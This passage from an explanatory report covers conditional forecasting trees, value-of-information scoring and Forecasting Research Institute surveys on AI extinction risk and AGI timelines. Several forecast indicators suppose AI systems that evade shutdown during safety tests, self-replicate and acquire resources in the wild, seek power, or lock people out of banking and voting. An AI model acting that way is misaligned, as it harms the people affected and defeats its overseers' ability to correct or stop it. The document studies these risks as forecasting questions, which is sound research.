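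The organiser annuls both forecasts if governments adopt only a partial measure, such as a cap in one country, a cap that exempts military projects or a licensing system. This leaves one forecast for a full cap and one for no cap at all. If a full cap had a 4% chance and a partial measure 16%, the organiser would discard both forecasts about one time in six. That wastes considerable effort, but without the rule, forecasters would have to guess how many of the "no cap" futures included a weaker cap.

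The outcome uses LEAP's standard of ability but not its tests of price and commercial availability, since a cap could affect both without affecting what AI can do. The experts vote after a one-year delay so that evidence of secret projects has time to emerge. Forecasters would also give their own probability that such a system will exist, separate from their forecast of the experts' vote.

Both branches require that AGI has not arrived by the start of 2029, which removes the bias towards late AGI that an open-ended condition creates. To control for the pace of progress, the organiser could ask for both forecasts twice, once assuming that by the end of 2027 AI can complete a month-long software project unaided, and once assuming that it can't. That date is before any qualifying cap begins.

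## How a conditional tree is built and scored

The Forecasting Research Institute developed the conditional tree to find out which forecasting questions are worth writing. A precise question about a compute cap, for example, takes a lot of work to write, and forecasters might learn very little about AGI from the answer. Researchers ask experts which near-term events, called indicators, would most change their forecast of a distant outcome, called the ultimate question. They then turn those events into forecasting questions and calculate how informative each one is.

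In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the method to ask whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They counted this as having happened if the world's population fell below 5,000 and AI was a proximate cause. The same procedure would work for an ultimate question about AGI.

### How to read a tree

A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network. A full Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events, with arrows linking related ones and a table of probabilities for each event. With four yes-or-no indicators and one ultimate question, the tables can need 31 separate probabilities. A conditional tree keeps only a few indicators, orders them by date, and shows how each answer changes the forecast. McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees could learn the basics in about ten minutes.

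They illustrate the idea with made-up numbers about an infection. Learning that someone is vaccinated halves the chance that they are infected, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. A starting forecast of 10% would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%.

The multiplier for an indicator c and an ultimate question U is P(U | c) / P(U). It compares the forecast for U if c happens with the forecast made before knowing whether c happens. If a forecaster gives U a 10% chance today, 30% if c happens and 5% if it doesn't, the multiplier is 3, even though U is six times as likely with c as without it.

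Multipliers also can't exceed 1 / P(c). An event with a 20% chance can't raise a 10% forecast above 50%, because the probability of both the event and U can't exceed the probability of U. In FRI's finished trees, the multiplier at the end of a path compares the forecast given the whole path with the starting forecast, so readers shouldn't multiply it by the earlier ones.

### The interview

FRI's researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom had worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. They interviewed each person separately for about an hour and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

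The interviewer began by asking for a rough, unconditional probability for the ultimate question. FRI's interview guide warns that people often answer that disaster is very probable if nobody acts to prevent it, which leaves out every future in which somebody does.

The interviewee then spent five to ten minutes thinking of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a first date and would greatly raise the forecast if they did. They picked the best one, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new forecast assuming it happened. The interviewer added the event to a diagram on a shared screen and repeated the exercise for two later dates. Each interviewee chose two to five indicators.

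The dates were originally 2030, 2050 and 2070. They didn't suit people who expected rapid progress, so the interviewers began letting each person choose their own. If someone started with a very high forecast, the interviewer could ask for events that would lower it.

An interview of this kind fills in only a small part of a tree. Three yes-or-no indicators make eight possible paths, but the interviewer usually followed only the one on which the warning signs kept getting worse. The 10% minimum could also apply to an event's chance given the earlier ones, in which case three events that each barely met it would have only a 0.1% chance of all occurring.

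The researchers report that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and regret that the interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was. Some interviewees, mainly older professors, wouldn't stick to the format, and their ideas were difficult or impossible to turn into questions. The researchers also wonder whether starting at the latest date and working backwards would produce different indicators.

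### From an idea to a forecasting question

FRI's staff wrote the resolution criteria after the interviews because the experts had little time and few had practice writing them. For each idea, a writer drafted several versions and considered how each might wrongly resolve Yes or No, and how easy it would be to check and understand.

One expert's indicator was the arrival of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The staff's version resolves Yes if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such a system exists. This is easy to check, but forecasters have to predict one person's opinion, much as they have to predict a panel's opinion for LEAP's questions. The staff also changed thresholds and dropped conditions when an event seemed almost certain to happen or not to happen, so a finished question could differ noticeably from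 what the expert meant.

The interviews yielded 75 questions, too many for anyone to study closely. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, estimating how likely the indicator event was and how likely extinction would be if that event happened. The experts were too busy for this round, so five stand-ins who knew their views ranked the questions for them. The experts later found the stand-ins' choices no more informative than other questions.

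Thirteen questions advanced to a longer survey. Eleven came from the interviews, including two chosen at random from the lower half of the rankings to test the filter, and two were popular questions from Metaculus. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, while 11 experts each answered three or six chosen at random. FRI later restored two questions it had filtered out, and one of them ended up among the four best, so one-minute forecasts evidently miss some good questions.

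### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their forecast on the ultimate question. FRI measures the change with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old probability q:

KL(p ‖ q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

VOI is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

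VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c) ‖ P(U))

Take the forecaster who gives U a 10% chance, and suppose that the indicator has a 20% chance and would raise the forecast to 30%. The law of total probability supplies the forecast if the indicator doesn't happen:

P(U | not c) = (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.30) / 0.80 = 0.05

The divergence is 0.154 if the indicator happens and 0.017 if it doesn't, so:

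VOI = 0.20 × 0.154 + 0.80 × 0.017 = 0.044

The value is in nats because it uses natural logarithms; in base 2, it is 0.064 bits. VOI is also how much the forecaster expects learning the answer to improve their log score, a measure of accuracy based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

A figure of 0.044 nats means little by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the largest value any question could have. That would belong to a question that revealed the ultimate outcome itself, and it equals the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is:

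H(U) = −0.10 × ln(0.10) − 0.90 × ln(0.90) = 0.325

The indicator's share of the maximum is therefore 0.044 / 0.325, or about 14%. Using the share makes it fairer to compare people who start from very different forecasts. Someone who gives U a 0.1% chance has an entropy of only 0.008 nats, so no question could be worth as much to them as this one is to the forecaster at 10%.

VOI also equals the expected fall in entropy, although entropy can rise after a particular answer. Here it rises to 0.611 if the indicator happens, because a forecaster at 30% is less sure than one at 10%, and falls to 0.199 if it doesn't. Expected entropy is 0.281, 0.044 below the starting value. Divergence and the fall in entropy match only on average, though a footnote in *Conditional Trees* equates them for a single answer.

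### Why dramatic events score badly

The table compares this indicator with two others for the same forecaster. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the indicator is in futures where U happens than in futures where U doesn't.

| Indicator | Chance | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20% | 30% | 5% | 3.9 | 14% |
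| Dramatic and very unlikely | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 81 | 0.5% |
| Mild and likely | 50% | 15% | 5% | 1.6 | 4% |

The dramatic event would greatly change the forecast if it happened, but the forecaster is 99.9% sure it won't, and learning that it didn't happen would change the forecast very little. The mild event is about eight times as informative because the forecast benefits from learning either outcome. Ranked by likelihood ratio, the dramatic event would come first by a wide margin. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) notes that FRI's researchers adopted value of information (VOI) because likelihood ratios ignore how probable the indicator is.

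This also explains why the interviewees' preference for dramatic events was a problem. The researchers now question the 10% minimum because people may choose events close to 10% when more likely ones would often be more informative.

### Value of discrimination

FRI also calculates value of discrimination (VOD), which measures how much an indicator's answer should shrink the disagreement between two people. This is needed because an indicator can matter a great deal to both people, but if an answer would raise both forecasts, they may disagree as much as before.

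McCaslin and colleagues measure two people's disagreement by how much each would gain from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For forecasts a and b, this is KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a). A question's VOD is their disagreement today minus the disagreement they can expect once they know its answer.

Suppose a pessimist gives U a 40% chance and an optimist gives it 10%. They consider whether, by 2030, an AI system will evade shutdown during a safety test.

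| | Chance of the indicator | Forecast today | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 50% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Optimist | 10% | 10% | 37% | 7% |

The calculation needs a single probability for the indicator, so the researchers take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. The pessimist's odds are 1 to 1 and the optimist's are 1 to 9, which gives 1 to 3, or 25%. Disagreement is 0.54 nats today, 0.07 if the indicator happens and 0.40 if it doesn't, so the expected disagreement afterwards is 0.32. The VOD is the difference, 0.22 nats, or 41% of the original disagreement. The gap between the two people should shrink from 30 percentage points to about 20.

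The pessimist and the optimist each expect the other's forecast to shift more, on average, than their own. A consistent forecaster expects their own forecast to stay the same on average, since otherwise they should change it now. The pessimist expects the optimist to end up at 22% on average, and the optimist expects the pessimist to end up at 32%.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call an indicator a convergent crux if it should narrow a disagreement and a divergent crux if it should widen it. A divergent crux has a negative VOD. Real convergent cruxes seem much weaker than the invented one here, since one of the best they found should close about 5% of the gap.

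### Forecasting every combination

The combined score of several indicators isn't necessarily the sum of their separate scores. Two indicators that each capture 14% of the maximum capture only 14% between them if they always happen together. They could capture more than 28% if each matters mainly in combination with the other.

FRI therefore followed the main survey with one about combinations of indicators. The four best indicators have 16 possible combinations of Yes and No. FRI asked the superforecasters how likely each combination was, and how likely extinction would be if it occurred. The probabilities of the 16 combinations had to add up to 100%. Respondents could see the headline forecast their answers implied and revise their earlier answers about single indicators. Seven of the eight superforecasters completed this second survey.

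The researchers can use the answers to build a tree with up to four indicators. To leave an indicator out, they merge pairs of combinations, adding their probabilities and averaging their forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. FRI considered the exercise too laborious for the experts, so its diagram for them shows three indicators side by side instead of a tree.

Combining several people's answers into one tree can distort them, and the tree may show far more risk than any of them believes. FRI averaged respondents' probabilities for each combination and, separately, their forecasts given that combination. Suppose one person gives a combination a 1% chance and extinction a 50% chance if it occurs, while another answers 19% and 2%. Each person's answers imply at most a 0.5% chance that both the combination and extinction occur, but the averages, 10% and 26%, imply a 2.6% chance.

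### A good warning sign can be a poor lever

A high VOI doesn't show that an indicator affects the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in a tree to be causal or ask the experts whether the links were causal.

Will Aldred raised the issue in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The experts had rated extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot" as without one. In a warning shot, AI systems cut large numbers of people off from their money, the vote or the internet. Aldred agreed that this would be evidence of dangerous AI, but pointed out that it could also frighten governments into acting, which would lower the risk. The multiplier combines both effects, as does the gap between the two forecasts in a conditional pair.

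FRI replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not have expected this kind of incident to provoke much response. In its earlier project with a similar group of concerned experts, FRI had asked about escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage. Those experts said such incidents would lower their forecasts, mostly for the reason Aldred gave. Either way, a government that kept warning shots secret would hide evidence of the danger without reducing it.

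A tree about AGI would have the same problem. This illustrative tree uses invented numbers and matches the opening example of war and AGI. Every forecast in it assumes that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, which avoids the bias towards late AGI.

- AGI by 2035: 48%
  - War over Taiwan by the end of 2028 (10% chance): 30%
    - Pause in 2029 or 2030 (10%): 39%
    - No pause (90%): 29%
  - No war (90%): 50%
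    - Pause in 2029 or 2030 (20%): 58%
    - No pause (80%): 48%

War has a multiplier of about 0.6 and captures 1.1% of the maximum VOI. The overall chance of a pause is 19%. The forecast is 57% with a pause and 46% without one, so a pause has a multiplier of about 1.2 and captures about 0.6% of the maximum VOI. As in the earlier pause example, the multiplier is above 1 because governments are more likely to pause when AI progress alarms them, so a legislator shouldn't read it as the effect of pausing.

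A low score can also mislead. Suppose a treaty would halve a 10% risk but has only a 1% chance of passing. Its share of the maximum VOI is 0.05%, a tenth of the score for the dramatic event in the earlier table. The treaty scores low because forecasters don't expect it to pass, but that is no reason for a government that could get it passed to ignore it. Ranking policies by VOI would favor those whose passage is most uncertain, whether or not they work best.

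### Trees as models of what experts think

Molly, working with Rajashree Agrawal, proposes using conditional forecasts to make experts' models of the world explicit. Good generalist forecasters often predict better than specialists who know far more. Molly thinks this is because the generalists are skilled at putting numbers on what they know, and compares the specialists to farmers, who understand crops but don't seem to beat traders at trading crop futures. If that is right, helping experts express their beliefs as probabilities could produce better forecasts than either group makes now.

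The expert starts with one indicator, asks why it matters, and adds other events that bear on it until they form a network. Each conditional forecast is a parameter of the model. Mutual information, which equals value of information (VOI) when the forecasts are consistent, measures the strength of each link. Indicators must not overlap with the ultimate question. For example, "AGI arrives by 2035 and unemployment doubles" would look informative about AGI only because it contains the answer.

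Two experts can then compare networks. One might find that AGI by 2035 depends mostly on the supply of chips, and the other that it depends mostly on whether governments intervene. Each can copy the other's structure, fill in their own probabilities and see what forecast comes out. If they still disagree, they can look for the probabilities that cause the disagreement.

Surveys usually ask everybody the same questions, which can hide such differences. In Molly's example, Arjun sees two questions about how institutions will cope as almost the same, because he thinks in terms of general institutional competence. Bernice thinks about each crisis separately, so she needs both questions. Molly therefore suggests that they forecast on each other's trees instead of a common one.

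The method doesn't require an expert's forecasts to agree with each other. In the earlier example of an expert whose forecast rose from 10% to 13% after considering a related event, Molly's formula would still use the original 10%. With the illustrative figures, the score is 0.095 nats, of which 0.090 is the VOI at the revised forecast and 0.005 is the divergence between 13% and 10%. An event therefore scores higher if considering it changes the expert's forecast, even before anyone knows whether it will happen. A careless answer would raise the score in the same way, so somebody should first check that the expert meant it.

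### Using language models to find indicators

FRI's procedure took more than 20 interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of the work. Dai and colleagues tested how well eight language models can propose informative indicators. Each model received recent news about 293 Polymarket questions and, for each question, proposed one indicator that should resolve within a 30-day window. Another model then determined how and when each indicator had resolved, and the researchers compared the market's price on the ultimate question in the 24 hours before and after that resolution.

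Each indicator gets only one answer, so this method can't measure the VOI of a single indicator, but the average divergence over many indicators estimates their average VOI. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the most informative moment in hindsight. Stronger models released since then would probably do better, because scores in the test correlated closely with general ability.

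Small differences in an indicator's wording had large effects on its score. For a market on whether the items stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, one model's indicator was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect. Another model's indicator required both an arrest and charges. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, the price jumped, and the first indicator scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, after traders had already adjusted, and the second indicator scored 0.002 bits.

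Asking a model what its own forecasts depend on may not work either. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus events several times each, and looked for factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. The cruxes models named in advance matched these questions less often than if the two lists had been shuffled at random. In the basketball test, this happened even though the models saw all the scouting reports behind the forecasts. Reading a single finished forecast helped but still missed many of the cruxes. Anyone who wants to interview a language model in place of an expert should therefore have it make the forecast many times and compare its reasons.

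## What the conditional tree studies found about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has published two studies that rank near-term events by how much they would change forecasts of AI risk. McCaslin and colleagues asked about human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a slightly broader "existential catastrophe". Neither study is about when AGI will arrive, and people can agree about AGI but disagree about these outcomes. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics and worried experts gave median chances of 90% and 88% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but their median forecasts of a catastrophe by the same year were 0.12% and 20%.

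### Tree questions against popular ones

McCaslin and colleagues built the trees by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They found the experts through recommendations, so the group wasn't a cross-section of AI researchers. Thirteen of the experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, while the superforecasters' estimates were much lower. The raters were similarly divided, with eight superforecasters giving an average risk of 0.25% and 11 experts giving an average of 17%.

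To test whether the interviews were worthwhile, the researchers had the superforecasters rate 13 questions from the trees and 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The researchers chose the popular questions mainly by how many people had answered them. A question's score is its share of the maximum value of information (VOI).

Among questions resolving by 2030, tree questions were on average nine times as informative as popular ones (p = .025). Among questions with later deadlines, tree questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). The table gives the scores of some notable questions, including two from Metaculus, which are marked with an asterisk.

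| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is inadequate | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
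| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI arms race with no clear winner | 2030 | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| A machine beats graduate students in an exam* | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| The US limits compute* | 2050 | 0.13% | Not asked |

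Even the better questions would reduce superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction only slightly. The tree questions for 2030 had an average score of 1.2%, so the answer to a typical one would remove about a hundredth of that uncertainty.

The comparison also favored the tree questions. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, popular questions are usually popular because people care about the answer itself. The one about a language model beating a chess grandmaster, which scored 0.00%, wasn't written to shed light on extinction. Most of the tree questions had also passed a filter that relied partly on quick ratings from the same superforecasters. So the result is decent evidence that people who look for informative questions find better ones than those at the top of a popularity ranking. It doesn't show that they need a tree to do it, because the researchers didn't compare the trees with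 a simpler method, such as asking experts to email their three most informative questions.

The experts rated only two of the ten popular questions, and they ranked one of them third of the 13 in their survey. That question was whether a machine will outscore at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam by 2040, and it was the closest in the study to a question about AGI's arrival. The superforecasters gave this a 53% chance but on average wouldn't have changed their extinction forecasts if it happened. The experts gave it a 60% chance and would have raised their extinction forecasts by a factor of 1.4.

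Experts would learn more from distant events than from near ones. Questions with deadlines between 2040 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. The difference was significant (p = .043) and persisted when any one question or respondent was removed. This is discouraging for a government that wants early warning, since the answers the experts would find most useful are decades away.

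### How one person can make a question look important

The superforecasters' top question for 2030 ranked first because of one forecaster. That person gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet, but would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question scored 25% for this person. The other seven gave the event an 18% chance on average, and on average wouldn't have changed their extinction forecasts. Without the outlier, the question's average score falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and it drops from first to fifth of the eight questions for 2030.

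An event this rare usually scores badly, but this one scores well because the forecaster saw so little risk overall. A 0.5% chance of the event, multiplied by a 10% chance of extinction if it happens, is 0.05%, which is half of the forecaster's total risk of 0.1%. So learning that the event hadn't happened would halve the forecast.

McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because one unusual person among eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. But this person's views weren't stable. In the quick round about two months earlier, the same question had scored only 1.8% for this person. The pathogen question scored 43% in the quick round and 1.2% in the main survey, though its wording had changed in between.

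Other superforecasters' ratings also shifted between the two rounds. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the rounds' scores was 0.03, no better than chance. The question about deep learning revenue got a score of zero from every superforecaster in the quick round but ranked second in the main round. Scores for later questions were more stable, mostly because one person gave an extreme answer to the question about a million deaths in both rounds. That question accounts for about two-thirds of the combined score of the six later tree questions.

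After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between any two questions in either group. The questions' order in the table could easily change with a new set of raters.

The finished tree is just as sensitive to individual forecasters. Seven superforecasters forecast the probability of extinction for all 16 combinations of four events: the lockout from basic services, the feasible pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. Their combined forecast was 10.7 times its starting value if all four happened and 0.3 times if none did. The starting value was 0.94%, almost four times the group's average of 0.25% in the main survey some months before. Two of the seven had raised their forecasts since that survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Those changes add half a percentage point to the group's average, which is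 most of the rise. Much of the remainder probably comes from averaging the probabilities of the combinations separately from the extinction forecasts.

### When "no aligned AGI" is good news

If no aligned AGI exists by 2070, the experts would on average raise their extinction forecasts by a factor of 1.5, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. This was the only tree question that on average lowered the superforecasters' forecasts.

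The question resolves Yes unless some AI system meets four conditions. It must do well on exam questions in 57 subjects, solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, pass the best available alignment tests and convince most leading safety researchers that it is truly aligned. The question could therefore resolve Yes because every AGI is dangerous or because there is no AGI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters had the second possibility in mind.

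An invented example shows that this alone could explain the split. Two forecasters agree on a 40% chance of no aligned AGI by 2070. They also agree that the risk of extinction is 10% in a world with an aligned AGI (where dangerous systems may also exist), 40% in a world with only unaligned AGI, and 2% in a world with no AGI. They differ only in how they divide the 40%. The first assigns 36% to no AGI and 4% to only unaligned AGI, while the second assigns 15% and 25%. Learning that there is no aligned AGI would lower the first forecaster's estimate of extinction risk from 8% to 6% and raise the second's from 16% to 26%.

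In this example, the lack of an aligned AGI is evidence about which world the forecaster is in, not a source of protection. The two forecasters start with different ideas of what that evidence means. A question about AGI "if there is no binding AI treaty by 2035" would work the same way, since governments might fail to agree on a treaty because they can't cooperate or because AI has stalled and they see no need for one.

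### Limits on compute and an arms race

The two questions most relevant to policy and geopolitics are near the bottom of the table. The Metaculus question on compute restrictions scored 0.13%, and the tree question on an arms race scored 0.26%. Given the questions' full wording, these low scores are doubtful evidence that superforecasters think neither issue matters much.

The compute question resolves Yes if any federal, state or local government in the United States legally limits the computer hardware or computing capacity available to a person, project or company before 2050. A county cap on the size of a local data centre to protect the electricity supply might qualify. A federal law requiring a licence to train frontier models wouldn't, because only restrictions on the general amount of computing resources count. A forecaster who learned only that the answer was Yes would therefore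 know very little about whether governments had slowed AI down.

The arms race question started as an expert's worry that people would see AI as a winner-takes-all contest and race one another, with nobody clearly ahead. FRI's staff wrote two ways for it to resolve Yes by 2030:

- The US and Chinese governments each invest at least 0.5% of their country's GDP in AI research over some two-year period, the rate of joint US-Chinese AI publications falls by at least half from its 2022 level, and the smaller of the two economies is at least 70% the size of the larger.
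- Private investment in AI reaches 0.5% of gross world product in 2030, and the second most valuable technology company is worth no more than 30% less than the most valuable.

An investment boom with two technology companies of similar value would meet the second set of criteria even if the US and China were cooperating closely. Both groups put the chance of a Yes at just under 40%, so the question's low score isn't due to a Yes being unlikely. Either they didn't think an arms race would affect the risk much, or they didn't think a Yes would be good evidence of one.

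FRI's staff did not develop some of the most direct policy ideas into complete questions, including one expert's indicator that governments would fail to expand regulation enough to deal with powerful AI, and another's scenario of a world descending into violence on the scale of the Second World War. The experts' concern about politics still appears in a question that combines heavy spending on AI, difficult alignment and little attention from politicians, which they scored at 10.19%. The question measures political attention by how often members of Congress mention AI safety, compared with how often they mentioned the pandemic in 2021. But a few people account for much of the score. When the researchers rescaled each expert's answers to remove differences in how boldly people respond, the question dropped from second place to eighth.

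The tree study provides little evidence on whether policy matters, because only superforecasters rated the compute question and no question in the main survey assumed a pause, a treaty or a war between major powers. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about some of these events directly.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle the matter. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were mostly AI safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of the concerned group.

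Participants forecast whether, by 2100, humanity would go extinct or suffer a collapse that would keep the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, they argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. They and the researchers proposed roughly 250 events that might explain the disagreement. The participants forecast 33 of these in about ten minutes each and four more in about an hour each.

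The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three gave the policy response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had started to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments in terms close to the other side's own.

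Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of the disagreement about AI risk either. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether an evaluation group such as METR, then called ARC Evals, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would have raised their risk forecast tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance and would have become slightly less worried if it didn't happen. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Nobody forecast combinations of events, so the study doesn't show how much of the disagreement several such questions would explain together.

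Each side's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it trusts would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from an earlier FRI tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimate had halved. These questions score well because a change of mind among well-informed people would probably reflect important news, but they don't show in advance what that news might be.

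Rosenberg and colleagues also looked at the question each participant had individually found most informative. The median score for that question was 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because anyone who hastily rates more than 30 events will overrate some of them, and taking each person's top score tends to select those mistakes.

Forecasts over longer horizons explained more of the disagreement. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a similar 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a 50% fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Many sceptics thought that powerful AI would come this century but that society would have time to deal with its dangers.

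### A pause, a law and a war

Several of the ten-minute questions were about policies and shocks. The table shows the concerned group's median answers. Participants estimated the risk if each event happened, and the researchers used participants' other answers to calculate the risk if it didn't.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 22% | 0.27% |
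| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22% | 0.71% |
| US law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% | 0.00% |
| Corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 26% | 0.67% |
| Declared war lasting a year between two major powers | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.04% |

The pause has a very low score mainly because the group thought a pause improbable, even though the median risk given a pause is less than half the risk without one. Calculated from the medians in the table, its score would be about 0.5%. If the group had given a pause a 50% chance and kept the same two risk forecasts, the score would be 3.7%. A testing law scores zero because the concerned participants, who thought one likely, expected the same risk with or without one.

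Rosenberg and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions from gaps like the 13 points between the two pause forecasts. Based on participants' comments, they think most participants took into account everything an event would reveal about the world in 2030. For example, governments that could enforce an international pause by then would probably be good at managing AI in other ways too, so the gap isn't an estimate of what the pause itself would achieve.

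The same caution applies to the war forecasts. For the concerned group, a war between major powers was the second most informative event by 2030, after the alignment researchers' change of mind. It was uninformative for the median sceptic, who gave war a 2% chance. The sceptics' forecasts also barely depended on policy, as their median risk was 0.09% given a pause and 0.10% without one.

Group medians can also suggest links that few individuals believe in. The concerned group gave a 30% chance to the event in a question about China and Taiwan, and its median risk was 22% if the event happened and 10% if it didn't. Those figures imply a score of about 3% and an overall risk of about 14%, which is well below the group's actual median of 20% or more. But the median participant's score was 0.04%. The 22% and the 10% are medians of two separate sets of answers, and any single participant may not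 have given both.

### Trees for other outcomes

A tree about AGI dates could reuse some of the 75 questions from the 2024 study. One is whether deep learning will "hit a wall", either because experts and forecasting sites push back their expected dates for advanced AI by 20 years or because private investment in AI falls below its 2018 level. Another is how large the largest training run will be by 2030. A policy question covers poor cooperation between the United States and China, which includes chip export controls that last more than ten years. In the filtering round, the superforecasters judged these questions only by how informative they would be about extinction. A question about a slowdown could easily score near zero on that test and still be very informative about whether AGI arrives by 2035.

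FRI has also tried the method on baseball games, where results come quickly enough to check. Molly and Agrawal tried their related method on social trends, such as the share of the world's married couples that will be same-sex in 2050. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, they argue that it is especially useful for new technologies, because experts disagree about their causes as well as their probabilities.

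In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened a public forecasting series on Metaculus with the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators (the lockout from basic services, deep learning revenue, the power-seeking AI and the million deaths), and a conditional pair linking each indicator to extinction. They also posted the questions on Manifold. They regarded this partly as an experiment, because they suspected that such long, technical questions would be less fun to forecast and would attract fewer people.

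Two of the indicators have deadlines in 2030 and the other two in 2050. After the 2030 indicators resolve, the researchers could ask the original forecasters to estimate extinction risk again and check whether their estimates changed as much as they had predicted, which would test how well people can predict their own changes of mind. The conditional pairs run until 2100, and probably no one could score them if extinction happened.

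## Surveys that give experts a scenario or a policy to assume

Researchers can choose a few conditions in advance, describe them in detail and pay a panel to forecast the same outcomes under each one. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tree studies instead judged many events quickly. The institute and its collaborators have also run surveys with detailed conditions, covering catastrophes, cybercrime, economic growth and epidemics. Most of these conditions are levels of AI progress, and a few are policies.

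### What the fee buys

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, paid economists and AI professionals $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work. Superforecasters received $60 an hour, and members of the public received a flat $30 or $40. The survey took eight hours on average. Pay did not depend on how likely a scenario was, and more than 60 economists forecast growth under rapid AI progress, though they gave that scenario only a 14% chance on average. By contrast, Manifold's market on chip prices after an invasion of Taiwan attracted five traders.

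The researchers invited 4,866 experts and offered $100 an hour, but only 147, or about 3%, finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the answers of experienced and non-European respondents. This weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how interesting the respondents already found AI.

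The fee also didn't depend on accuracy, whereas traders who are wrong about 2050 lose their stakes. The researchers offered prizes for the best written explanations, including ten of $500 for the experts. A judge can award such a prize within weeks, decades before a forecast for 2050 can be scored. But a bad forecast can come with a persuasive explanation.

These surveys give researchers experts' reasons as well as their numbers. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of explanations from FRI's LEAP panel. Researchers can also ask respondents about inconsistent answers. Karger and colleagues contacted respondents whose conditional forecasts contradicted their overall ones and let them revise. Some inconsistencies remained. For 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question, the overall range of outcomes was too narrow for the probability they had given the rapid scenario. The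 curves the researchers fitted to the answers may account for some of these cases.

### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP's ninth wave

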